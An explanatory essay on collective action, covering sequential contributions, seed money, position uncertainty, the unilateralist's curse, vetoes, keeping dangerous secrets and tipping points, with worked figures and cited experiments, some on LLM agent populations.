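An early refusal is therefore safe only if enough later actors contribute. Suppose the group needs one more contribution and two actors are left. The first is decisive if the second would fail to contribute, so at these stakes it should wait only if the second is at least 80% likely to contribute. In a line of 1,000 that needs 500 contributions, the 501st actor has to rely on all 499 behind it. If each is independently 99% likely to contribute, the chance that all 499 do is less than 1%.

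### What players do when they move in turn

Erev and Rapoport (1990), in *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods*, tested the game with groups of five that needed three contributors. Groups did significantly better when players moved in turn and saw every earlier choice than when they chose privately. In a second experiment, groups whose players saw only how many others had already refused did significantly better than groups whose players saw only how many had contributed.

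A player who sees two refusals knows that a third would make the group fail, and so is certain to be decisive if the others contribute. Seeing a contribution is more encouraging, but a player who sees one and doesn't know how many people have already chosen can't tell whether the group will get the two more it needs without their help. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2023) used small samples, with 60 participants in 12 groups for each of the two versions with partial information.

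Knowing the order without seeing the choices helps much less. Rapoport put 70 students in games where four of seven had to contribute and told each one only their place in the order. In theory this is the same as everyone choosing at the same time, but 15% contributed when they were first and 40% when they were last, as if some assumed the earlier players had refused. The overall rate was about 29%, and seven people contributing independently at that rate would reach four contributions only about 11% of the time.

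Going first is also an advantage in a commons. In another of Rapoport's experiments, groups of five asked for units from a shared pool, and nobody got anything if the requests added up to more than the pool held. When players could see earlier requests, the first asked for 172 units on average and the fifth for 102. When they knew only their position in the order, the first asked for 139 and the fifth again for 102. Players adjusted their estimates of what earlier players had requested, but not of what later players would request, and Rapoport took this as a sign that people don't reason backwards from the end. So an adviser shouldn't assume that the last three actors will step in just because backward reasoning implies they should.

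Letting people choose when to move may reduce coordination failures. In *It's Your Turn*, Riyanto and Roy (2017) found that it did so in three-player threshold games.

### Leaving the rest to others

The effect of an early contribution on later ones depends on how contributions produce the good. Hal Varian showed in 1994 that when there is no threshold and each extra contribution produces more of the good, contributing in turn rather than simultaneously can lower the total but never raise it.

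Suppose that two firms share a lake and that each further unit of cleaning is worth less to them than the one before. Alone, the first firm, which values the lake more, would spend 10, and the second would spend 8. If they choose at the same time, the first spends 10 and the second spends nothing, because 10 is already more than the second would want to pay for. But if the first firm can move first and commit to spending nothing, the second will spend 8, which leaves the lake dirtier. The first firm saves 10 and loses only the last two units of cleaning, which are worth about 2.2 to it if the value of the lake rises with the logarithm of spending.

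This works only if the first firm can't add money later. If it can, the second firm may spend nothing and wait for the first to give in.

Simon Gächter and co-authors tested Varian's model in the laboratory. In one setting, contributions were lower when players moved in turn, as the model predicts, but first movers did not get the advantage it also predicts. When a first mover contributes little, later movers don't always make up the difference.

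### Bringing a threshold within reach

When a public good has a funding threshold, paying nothing can be a bad choice for whoever moves first. Suppose a bridge costs 8 and is worth 5 to each of two neighbours, who each make one payment in turn. If the first pays 2, the second would have to pay 6 for something worth 5, and refuses. If the first pays 3.50, the second finishes the bridge for 4.50. The larger first payment makes the second neighbour decisive in a project that would otherwise have failed.

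In theory, the first neighbour needs to pay only slightly more than 3. Normann and Rau (2015), in *Simultaneous and Sequential Contributions to Step-level Public Goods*, found that moving in turn improved provision and earnings in a two-player game of this kind, but second movers often punished first movers who gave less than half the required amount. It would be safer to advise the first neighbour to pay 4.

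When partners can keep adding money, Anat Admati and Motty Perry's 1991 model predicts an inefficient result even though contributions are sequential, as Anwar, Bruno and SenGupta (2022) note in *A Group Public Goods Game with Position Uncertainty*. Partners can't recover money they have already paid, so each has a reason to wait for the other to contribute more. The outcome is efficient if there is a threshold and a full refund when the project fails. In 2000, Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews were more hopeful about groups whose members can contribute repeatedly and see only the running total. If the members are patient enough, each can add a little at a time and stop if the total falls behind, so nobody ever risks much.

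In a larger group, one early contribution may achieve very little. In the example of the seven firms, the river stays clean if at least three treat their waste. Treatment costs a firm 1, and a clean river is worth 5 to each firm. Suppose one firm first makes a public, irreversible choice, and the other six then choose simultaneously, playing the better mixed equilibrium.

| First firm's public choice | Chance that each other firm treats its waste | Chance that the river stays clean | First firm's average payoff |
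|---|---|---|---|
| None (all seven choose at once) | 54% | 83% | 3.6 |
| Treats its waste | 46% | 84% | 3.2 |
| Refuses | 63% | 86% | 4.3 |

If the first firm treats its waste, the others treat theirs less often, and the river hardly benefits. If it refuses, three of the remaining six firms must still treat their waste, and each becomes more likely to do so. On these figures, a self-interested firm should refuse publicly.

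However, the six could also settle on the equilibrium in which none contributes. A single early contribution doesn't rule that out, because one more firm acting alone would only bring the total to two. Two early contributions do rule it out, because the river then needs only one more firm, as in the volunteer's dilemma, and a firm that expected the rest to do nothing would treat its waste.

### Seed money

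The economist James Andreoni used the same idea in 1998 to explain why charities collect large gifts privately before they open a campaign to the public. Suppose a campaign needs $3,000 and no donor would pay more than $1,000 for the result. If nobody else gives, no donor has a reason to give. Once the charity announces more than $2,000 in seed money, a donor would pay the remainder even if they expected nothing from anyone else, so "nobody gives" is no longer an equilibrium.

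List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested this in a real campaign for a research centre at the University of Central Florida. They wrote to 3,000 households in six groups of 500, and asked each group to help buy a separate $3,000 computer. The letters said the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price. At each level, they promised only one of the two groups a refund if the campaign failed. The table combines each pair of groups.

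| Seed money | Still needed from each group | Households that gave | Average gift | Average total per group | Groups that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $2,700 | 3.7% | $15 | $291 | 0 of 2 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | 6.4% | $26 | $834 | 0 of 2 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | 8.2% | $40 | $1,630 | 2 of 2 |

This is strong evidence that seed money works, because List and Lucking-Reiley assigned the households at random. It is much weaker evidence for Andreoni's explanation. His theory implies that giving should jump from nothing to at least the full $3,000 once the seed money is large enough, but giving rose steadily. Seed money also helped about as much in the groups with a refund, even though the refund should already have removed the danger that seed money is supposed to remove. List and Lucking-Reiley saw promise in Lise Vesterlund's theory that early gifts show later donors that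 the charity is a good one.

No donor was decisive either. The largest gift was $250, and both successful groups passed their goal by more than that, while the other four fell short by over $1,100. The donors couldn't have known this when they gave, but the chance of deciding the outcome can hardly have been why most of them gave.

An adviser can tell an early donor that, according to the table, each extra dollar of seed money brought in roughly 80 cents from other people. That is a good return for a donor who wants the computer bought, but a charity that put up the seed money itself, hoping to profit, would have lost money.

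Early moves also seem to matter when some members are richer than others. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, Communication and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change*, ran a version of the collective-risk game with a 50% risk of loss. Inequality made success less likely, and letting players announce what they intended to give made it much more likely. In the groups that succeeded, rich players tended to signal early that they would carry more of the burden. The researchers didn't assign players to send these signals, so the signals may have been partly a result of the group already being cooperative, rather than the cause of its success.

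### Not knowing who comes next

In a linear game, moving in turn doesn't normally help. Even if everyone copies the actor before them, the last actor has nobody left to influence and should take. The second-to-last actor can foresee this and should take too, and so on back to the first.

*Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty* (Gallice and Monzón, 2018) showed that this argument fails if actors don't know their place in the line. In its example, ten actors can each contribute 1, and each contribution gives each of the ten 0.25. Suppose everyone sees the previous actor's choice and contributes unless it was a refusal. One refusal then stops all later contributions.

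| Position | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 0 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 1 |
| Tenth | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Unknown, after seeing one contribution | 1.5 | 1.25 on average |

An actor who has seen a contribution and knows nothing else is equally likely to be anywhere from second to tenth. On average, five others have already contributed, so refusing brings in 1.25. Contributing leads later actors to contribute too and brings in 1.5. In general, full contribution is possible if the group gets back at least about 2 for every 1 contributed.

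The commons with a thousand actors easily meets this condition, since an actor gives up 1 by restraining and creates 5. If each actor could see what the two actors before it did but didn't know its own position, it would get 4 by restraining and about 2.5 on average by taking. Honest advice to a self-interested actor in this commons would then change from taking to restraining.

But if each actor who means to restrain has a 1% chance of taking by mistake, an unbroken chain lasts only about 100 more actors. Keeping it going is then worth about 0.5 to an actor, half of what the actor gives up by restraining, so the advice is again to take.

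Information about position also weakens the chain. Suppose ten actors each see the two before them. With no other clue to their position, they need a return of about 2.2. If each also gets a signal of its position that is right half the time, they need about 3.6, and if the signal is right 90% of the time, they need about 7.6.

In *Efficient Public Good Provision Between and Within Groups*, Anwar, Bruno and colleagues (2024) extended the model to groups that move in turn, with the members of each group choosing simultaneously. If a single refusal would make every later group refuse, each member is decisive, and the group faces a threshold game that succeeds only if everyone contributes. Larger groups need a higher return. When each group sees only the one before, by their formula, 100 people need a return of about 2.4 in ten groups of ten and about 3.8 in four groups of 25. They suggest that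 a fundraiser could approach donors in batches and tell each batch whether the previous one reached its target, without revealing which batch is last.

People do contribute in these conditions, but mostly for other reasons. Anwar and Georgalos had 96 people play ten rounds in groups of four. About a quarter behaved as Gallice and Monzón's model predicts. Most of the others either contributed when they saw that someone else had or contributed regardless. Very few always refused. Contributions were highest when players didn't know their position and saw only the choice just before theirs. The fundraiser's scheme might therefore work even if few donors follow the reasoning behind it.

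### Advising someone who could go first

The adviser should first find out whether anyone will see the principal's move before making their own. If nobody will, moving first is no different from moving at the same time as everyone else, and the estimate of the chance of being decisive stands. The adviser must also tell the principal what it knows about the order of moves. If the principal moves last, nobody is left to influence, so it would be false to tell them that others may follow.

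A visible move influences others only if the principal can't easily take it back. Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001), in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, found evidence that contributions can rise when players can commit in small steps. A donation is hard to reverse, but restraint in a commons is easy to reverse, since a boat that stays in port this week can go out next week. Catching fish can't be undone, so in a fishery an early refusal to hold back is more believable than early restraint, unless the owner who holds back also puts down a deposit.

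The effect of moving early also depends on how many more commitments are needed. If a fishery needs 600 boats to hold back, the first owner to do so leaves 599 still needed and makes nobody else decisive. Other owners may copy the first, but that is a separate effect and needs its own evidence. If 590 owners commit together, only ten more are needed, which greatly changes each remaining owner's chance of being decisive. An adviser to one early mover should therefore ask who else would commit at the same time.

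A self-interested principal may do better by publicly refusing to contribute, as the first two of the five actors did. An adviser can say so, but should add that the gain comes from making others pay, that those others may refuse out of anger, and that the good is lost if a third actor also refuses. A principal who counts everyone's gains equally has no reason to shift the burden to others, and has good reason to contribute. If the last three actors are each 90% reliable, a contribution from the second raises the chance of success from 73% to 81%. This is worth about 2 to the five actors combined, and it raises the group's total payment by only about 0.3 because the third actor can then keep its money.

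## When any single actor can act for the whole group

In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone agrees that somebody should act, and the danger is that nobody will. When actors disagree about whether an act is good, the danger is that one of them will go ahead despite the others' objections. If ten laboratories know how to make a dangerous virus, any one of them can publish the method, and the other nine can't take it back.

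*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that groups like this act too often, even if every member cares only about the common good, and called this problem the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is the European rabbit in Australia. Many people could have released rabbits there, and it took only one who thought it was a good idea. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, saying a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

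### How honest errors lead to a harmful act

In the model, N actors each consider an act that has the same value V for the group whoever carries it out. Nobody knows V. Each actor's estimate equals V plus a random error, and each acts if its own estimate is positive. The errors are independent and average zero, so the actors have no bias towards optimism. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, an actor holds back with probability F(−V), and the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is

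1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose the act is truly worth −1 and actors' errors in estimating its value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An actor then wrongly judges the act worthwhile only if its error is above +1, which happens 16% of the time.

| Actors able to act | Chance that the harmful act happens | Highest estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −1.00 |
| 2 | 29% | −0.44 |
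| 5 | 58% | +0.16 |
| 10 | 82% | +0.54 |
| 20 | 97% | +0.87 |

The average of ten estimates would usually be close to −1, and it gets more accurate as the group grows. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which moves further from the truth as the group grows. Auctions have the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. If bidders independently estimate the value of the same item, the one who overestimates it most tends to win and pay too much.

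Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the laboratory creation of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, was a case of the unilateralist's curse. If a line of research is best left alone, 99 out of 100 scientists can avoid it and the remaining one can still carry it out.

### What an actor should ask before acting

A laboratory considering whether to publish the virus method is decisive only if all the others hold back. It should therefore ask what it would believe if it alone judged publication worthwhile.

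*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* applies this reasoning to scientists deciding whether to publish a risky paper. Suppose there are five scientists, the paper is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each scientist's impression is right 75% of the time. A scientist who has a favourable impression and considers nothing else would put the chance that the paper is beneficial at 75%. But if the other four are holding back because their impressions are unfavourable, then four of the five impressions are unfavourable, and the chance falls to 1 in 28.

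But if all five reason this way, they all stay silent whatever their impressions, so the silence of the other four is no longer evidence of anything. A scientist with a favourable impression should then publish after all. A mixed equilibrium resolves this, with scientists who have favourable impressions publishing only some of the time. In a group of 15, each scientist with a favourable impression would publish about 15% of the time.

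When estimates are numbers, actors can make the same correction by requiring a higher estimate before they act. Bostrom and colleagues assumed that the values of possible acts follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation. A lone actor should then act on any positive estimate, but each of two actors should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four about 1. The same calculation gives about 1.13 for five actors. If all five use that threshold, the act worth −1 happens about 8% of the time instead of 58%, and an act worth +1 still happens about 95% of the time.

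A careful bidder makes a similar adjustment by bidding what the item would be worth if their bid won. Jurors may reason the same way, with worse results. When a conviction has to be unanimous, one juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt may therefore conclude that the others know better, and vote to convict. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that requiring unanimity can therefore lead to many wrongful convictions and acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

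Evidence on whether people make such corrections is mixed. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces results from a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which buyers bid for something whose value they didn't know. In a version that exposed them to the winner's curse, the best bid was about 3 and the average bid was 3.78. In a version designed to produce the opposite mistake, the best bid was about 1 and the average was 0.74. In a version where ignoring the problem didn't change the best bid, that bid was about 2 and the average was 2.03. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* cites more favourable evidence, including a 2003 study in which firms bidding in US federal auctions largely avoided the curse. An adviser probably shouldn't assume that the other actors have corrected their estimates, unless those actors are experienced and have suffered from such mistakes before.

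### Deciding as a group

Even perfect correction leaves a group far worse off than a vote would. The table shows the results of the formulas in *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* for 15 scientists whose individual impressions are right 75% of the time.

| How the scientists decide | Chance of publishing a harmful paper | Chance of withholding a beneficial paper |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 99% | Almost zero |
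| Each corrects for being the only one in favour | 43% | 18% |
| One scientist, chosen in advance, decides alone | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

The vote does so well because it uses all 15 impressions. Scientists who correct separately have to guess what the others think. Adding more scientists doesn't help, since the two error rates settle at about 42% and 19% in a very large group. If each scientist published only when at least 70% sure, a very large group would publish a harmful paper 12% of the time, but it would withhold a beneficial one 69% of the time.

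Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors who care about the common good become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias. Actors can adjust their own estimates, share their evidence or let the group decide.

Sharing evidence is the obvious place to start, but it isn't always possible. The actors may not know who else can act. In the virus case, circulating the details for a second opinion could itself cause the harm. Even when people can share evidence, they often still disagree after seeing the same facts and arguing about them.

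An actor can defer to the group without changing its own opinion. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, but it would waste what everyone else knows. It is better to use an existing institution or create one. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped their research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference the following February, where they agreed on guidelines. National laws are less useful when an act affects the whole world, because the country with the most favourable view of it can still allow it.

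If a vote is impossible, an actor can imagine one and go ahead only if it expects a majority to agree. Whether the vote is real or imagined, someone has to decide who gets a vote, and Bostrom and colleagues leave this open. A vote among those able to act may favour supporters, because people who thought the act harmful may never have developed the means to carry it out. It also excludes people who can't act but would suffer the consequences. If one country intends to go ahead whatever the result, the others may reasonably deny it a vote.

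A simple majority may also be too low a bar. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2012) considered cooling the planet with reflective particles in the stratosphere, which is so cheap that one state could do it alone. He called this a "free driver" problem, in contrast to the free-rider problem. He proposed requiring a supermajority, which in his model produces the best outcome for the world when wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act cause different amounts of harm. In the published version, Weitzman (2015) called the proposal exploratory because it depends on very strong assumptions.

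### When others' inaction is poor evidence

Conformity would have prevented some acts that now look admirable. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought a leak would do harm, but he leaked them and revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds other examples of people who defied those around them, such as Harriet Tubman and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that society already discourages dissent too much.

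Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, but suggest that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. They also suggest that past societies were so deferential to authority that the unilateralist's curse may have brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it means that an adviser can't use the model to tell whether a particular group acts too readily or too rarely.

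The inaction of others is evidence against an act only if they share the actor's aims and have judged the act on its merits. A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* pointed out that most of those who chose not to leak the papers Ellsberg released were involved in what the papers revealed. If they stayed silent to protect themselves, their silence is weak evidence about whether the leak would do good. An adviser should therefore find out why others have held back, and give little weight to the inaction of those who never considered the act or were afraid of being punished for it.

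Their judgments may also share errors. Suppose half of the variance in each actor's error comes from a common source, such as a flawed report they have all read. With five actors, the chance that the act worth −1 goes ahead falls from 58% to about 41%, because there are fewer independent chances for someone to be badly wrong. But the chance that a majority wrongly favours the act rises from 3% to about 11%, because a vote can't cancel an error everyone shares. An actor should then make a smaller correction when the others hold back, and the group should rely less on its vote.

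Unanimity can be a warning sign. *When Consensus Acquits* notes that standard jury models assume independent judgments. It argues that if someone may have captured the judges, the best rule can be to acquit a defendant whom they unanimously condemn. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, acquitted defendants in such cases.

Correcting for the unilateralist's curse matters less when other people will check the act later. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) describes a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because several later stages of development exist to detect such dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of disaster, weakly regulated activities and new technologies. For example, when companies began putting lead in petrol in the 1920s,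 governments had no effective way to catch the harm.

### When every member holds a veto

If any single member of a group can block an act, the group errs in the opposite direction. Suppose the act is worth +1 and each of five members vetoes it if their estimate is negative. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group blocks this good act 58% of the time. With ten members, that rises to 82%.

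Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto most resolutions. Many vetoes reflect national interests, but some may reflect different estimates of what a resolution would achieve. *EA and the current funding situation*, an essay about charitable funding, uses the term "bureaucrat's curse" for the problem that arises when any one person can block a plan. It describes cases in which people with good plans asked for feedback and then felt it would be irresponsible to continue after one strong objection.

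A member thinking of using a veto should apply the same correction in reverse, by asking what they would believe if everyone else had judged the act worthwhile. The group can also change its voting rule. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) argues that majority rule combined with a right of veto works better than requiring everyone to vote in favour. Under that rule, members can vote against a proposal without blocking it.

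### Breaking restraint and securing it

The virus method stays secret only if all ten laboratories withhold it, so any one of them can release it. As Anomaly explains in *Why Cooperate?* (2009), a review of Scott Barrett's book of the same name, a single country could build a defence against asteroids, but eradicating polio needs every country. Releasing a dangerous secret is like building the defence, and keeping it is like eradicating polio. Barrett devotes a chapter to mutual restraint, meaning agreement on what states ought not to do.

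Suppose each of the other nine laboratories is 95% likely to keep the secret, independently of the rest. If the tenth publishes, the secret is lost, but if it doesn't, the secret has a 63% chance of surviving. With 99 other laboratories, that chance would be 0.6%. One actor's good judgment also can't make up for the others' errors. In the earlier example with five actors, one who resolved never to act would reduce the chance of the harmful act only from 58% to 50%.

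The problem grows over time, because every laboratory must keep the secret each year and a single publication reveals it permanently. If each of ten laboratories has an independent 1% chance of publishing in any year, the secret has about a 13% chance of lasting 20 years.

Agreements have the same weakness. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) observes that an agreement between sovereign parties needs every party's signature, while most treaties, including the Paris climate agreement, let any party withdraw. A rule that nobody may leave without everyone's consent works only if something outside the agreement enforces it, such as a court or money the parties have put up as security. Without enforcement, a joint slowdown by AI developers would last only as long as all of them chose to continue.

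An adviser can therefore tell a laboratory that publishing would certainly end the secret, but not that silence will preserve it. If the laboratory loses 1 unit of benefit by staying silent and gains 5 if the secret survives, silence is in its interest as long as the chance that the other nine all stay silent is above 20%. Each of them must then be at least about 84% likely to stay silent. A laboratory that wants to publish may too readily assume that the method will come out anyway. The adviser should ask for evidence, because if all ten laboratories make that assumption, they will release a secret they might otherwise have kept.

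The adviser can also suggest reducing the number of actors who could break restraint. If five of the ten laboratories permanently gave up the ability to reproduce the method, and each of the others remained 95% reliable, the chance of keeping the secret would rise from 60% to 77%.

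## When one actor's restraint leads others to follow

An early move can lead others to follow by changing what they stand to gain, but people also copy each other for other reasons. An actor whose restraint is far too small to matter by itself could still decide the outcome if enough others hold back because of it.

In the commons with a thousand actors, an actor who restrains gives up 1 and gets back 0.005. If F others restrain because of that actor, the return rises to 0.005 × (1 + F). Restraint therefore leaves a self-interested actor better off when more than 199 others follow.

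### A crowd that depends on one person

The best-known model of such a chain reaction comes from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978). In this model, each person in a crowd has a personal threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before that person will. A provision threshold, by contrast, belongs to the whole group. Personal thresholds exist because a rioter is less likely to be arrested when many others are rioting, and some people need more of this safety than others.

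Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Now replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so there is only one rioter.

Almost everyone in the original crowd is decisive. If the person with a threshold of 49 had gone home, 49 people would have joined and the other 50 would not have.

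Granovetter also showed how fragile this result is. He imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a large city where each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. Just over half of these crowds stop at zero or one rioter, because by chance they contain nobody with a threshold of 0 or nobody with a threshold of 1. Everyone riots in only about 3% of them. Even the original crowd usually produced a single rioter when he simulated people paying more attention to friends than to strangers. So an adviser who knew the average and spread of thresholds in a city still couldn't promise a principal that others would follow.

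### Stable and unstable points

If r is the share of people acting now, the share acting next is F(r), the proportion whose personal thresholds are r or lower. The share stops changing when F(r) = r, which is where the graph of F crosses the 45-degree line.

Thomas Schelling drew diagrams of this kind in the 1970s and applied them to subjects such as jaywalking, bank runs and seminar attendance. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that the same group can have several equilibria. An equilibrium is stable if the curve crosses the diagonal from above, and the group returns to it after a small disturbance. It is unstable if the curve crosses from below. A group slightly under that point falls back and a group slightly over it keeps growing, so that point is the critical mass.

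The table applies this to one of Granovetter's examples, in which the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve centred on 25. It assumes that people stop if participation falls below their threshold.

| Standard deviation of thresholds | Participants without a push | Critical mass | Extra people, committed whatever others do, needed to tip the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
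| 13 | Nearly 100 | None | 0 |

The average person is equally willing in all three crowds, but one extra committed person brings in only about 0.3 others in the first crowd and everybody in the second. In the first crowd, more than 14 people would have to act at the same time if they might give up later, but four who never give up are enough, because each person they attract stays and helps to attract the next.

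### Who has to go first

Personal thresholds do not explain why one contribution should encourage or discourage the next. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*, argued that this depends on whether later contributions achieve more or less than earlier ones. Their example is residents phoning city hall about a pothole.

In a middle-class area, each call raises the chance of a repair by less than the one before. The first call makes the chance 40%, the second 70%, the third 80% and the fourth 85%. Suppose that a call costs 1 and the repair is worth 5 to most residents but 15 to one of them, who drives over the hole every day. If that resident calls first, one neighbour will make the second call, but a third is worth only 0.5 to anyone else, so the chance stays at 70%. If two neighbours call first, a third call is still worth 1.5 to the resident who cares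 most, so that resident makes it and the chance reaches 80%. Early calls discourage later ones, so the group does best when its least interested members call first, and the most interested have a reason to hide how much they care.

In a poor area with little political influence, returns accelerate. Twenty calls bring the chance of a repair to 1%, 40 calls to 10%, and 60 calls to 90%. Suppose the repair is worth 50 to each resident and each call costs the caller 1. Each of the first 40 calls is worth far less to the caller than it costs, so no one wants to start. Each of the last 20 adds about four percentage points and is worth 2 to the caller. If a resident had time to make all 40 early calls, and 20 neighbours then made one call each, that resident would have an expected benefit of 45 at a cost of 40. This resident is a critical mass of one, but only because the neighbours make the last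 20 calls. A resident who made all 60 calls alone would lose 15 on average.

A larger group is more likely to contain someone with enough interest and money to pay for a public good alone. Oliver and colleagues imagined 1,000 homes that would each lose $20,000 in value if a school closed, and a lawyer who could save the school for $100,000. No ordinary owner would pay that, but a developer with 50 unsold houses would lose $1 million and should pay the whole bill. If one person in 1,000 has enough interest and money, a group of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one, and a group of 5,000 has a 99% chance.

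Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, concluded that larger groups should act more often when the cost of a good barely depends on how many people share it, and less often when the cost rises with that number. A lawyer's fee is the first kind of cost, because it is the same whether a case helps 100 families or 5,000. Restraint in a commons usually has the second kind, because a fishery with 5,000 boats needs far more of them to hold back than a fishery with 100. A larger number of boat owners therefore helps them fund a lobbyist or a survey more than it helps them limit their catch.

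### Experiments on tipping

Researchers have measured critical mass most directly in naming games. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members paired off at random and typed a name for the same photograph of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always typed a different one.

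In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched. The largest minority that failed was 21%. One group that switched had just one more confederate than a group that didn't. This suggests that one person can decide whether a whole group switches, though the two groups contained different people and might have differed in other ways. Centola and colleagues did not expect the 25% threshold to be universal.

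The two names in that experiment were equally good, but Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, asked when a group will abandon a practice that has become worse for everyone. Most of their 54 laboratory societies had 20 members, who met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first, everyone earned more from blue. Over time, green became the better choice for a growing share of players, and eventually for all of them. But two players who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger for the player whose colour was less common.

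A player who expects to influence nobody gains by switching to green once the share of others who have switched reaches ½ × (1 − g/h), where g is the extra income from green and h is the largest penalty. Andreoni and colleagues call this share the tipping threshold. They changed the threshold in some societies and tried other remedies in the rest.

| What the researchers changed | Tipping threshold | Societies that switched to green |
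|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty | About 40% | 1 of 6 |
| A poll of which colour players preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other societies | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| A reward for the earliest to choose the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |

A player who believes that switching will bring the change forward by γ rounds needs fewer others to have switched already, because g/h in the formula becomes (1 + γ) × g/h. With a tipping threshold of 43%, someone would go first only if they expected to speed up the change by more than six rounds. With a threshold of 30%, one and a half rounds would be enough. This explains why small differences in incentives decided whether a whole society changed. The poll let people see that others would probably follow, without changing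 anyone's payoff.

Most of the players who switched first would have earned more if everyone had kept choosing blue, even in societies that switched. An honest adviser could have recommended that such a player switch for the group's sake, but rarely for their own.

Experiments with language models show how much the critical mass can vary. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), copies of a model played a naming game, usually in groups of 24. Two agents at a time each chose a letter, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had access only to the results of its own last few rounds, yet every group settled on a shared letter.

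The researchers then added agents that always chose a different letter. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% with one version of Llama 3, which was one agent in a group of 48, to 67% with Llama 2. The share also depended on which letter the group already used. With Llama 3.1, groups abandoned one of the letters without any such agents.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that a model following a memorised solution would keep an established letter instead of switching to a minority's choice. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't make the agents reliable stand-ins for people, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure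 in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) warns against using them that way.

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with four other models, found even greater differences. In one case, 3% of agents could move a DeepSeek population from one word to another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. For another pair of words, no committed group of any size could bring about the change. An adviser therefore can't assume that a figure such as 25% from one group and one choice will hold for another.

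### Matching others is not the same as holding back

A more basic difference between restraint and a naming game is the incentive to switch. Under the payoffs that Flint Ashery and colleagues used, an agent scores more by switching to a new letter once more than half of its partners use it. After that, nobody has to promote the new letter, because anyone who keeps the old one loses points. In the commons with a thousand actors, taking always earns 0.995 more than restraining, so a purely self-interested group has no critical mass. If a campaign persuaded 900 actors to restrain for a year, all of them would have a reason to stop when the campaign ended.

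A naming convention lasts until something disturbs it, whereas contributions to a linear public good usually fall from round to round. Language models show the same contrast. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation in a public-goods game began at roughly 40% to 60% and declined over ten rounds.

People can still have personal thresholds for restraint if they want to do their share, fear disapproval or dislike being the only one to hold back. Many players in the earlier experiments did contribute after seeing someone else contribute. But this willingness has to outweigh what they lose by holding back, and seeing even a few others take can weaken it.

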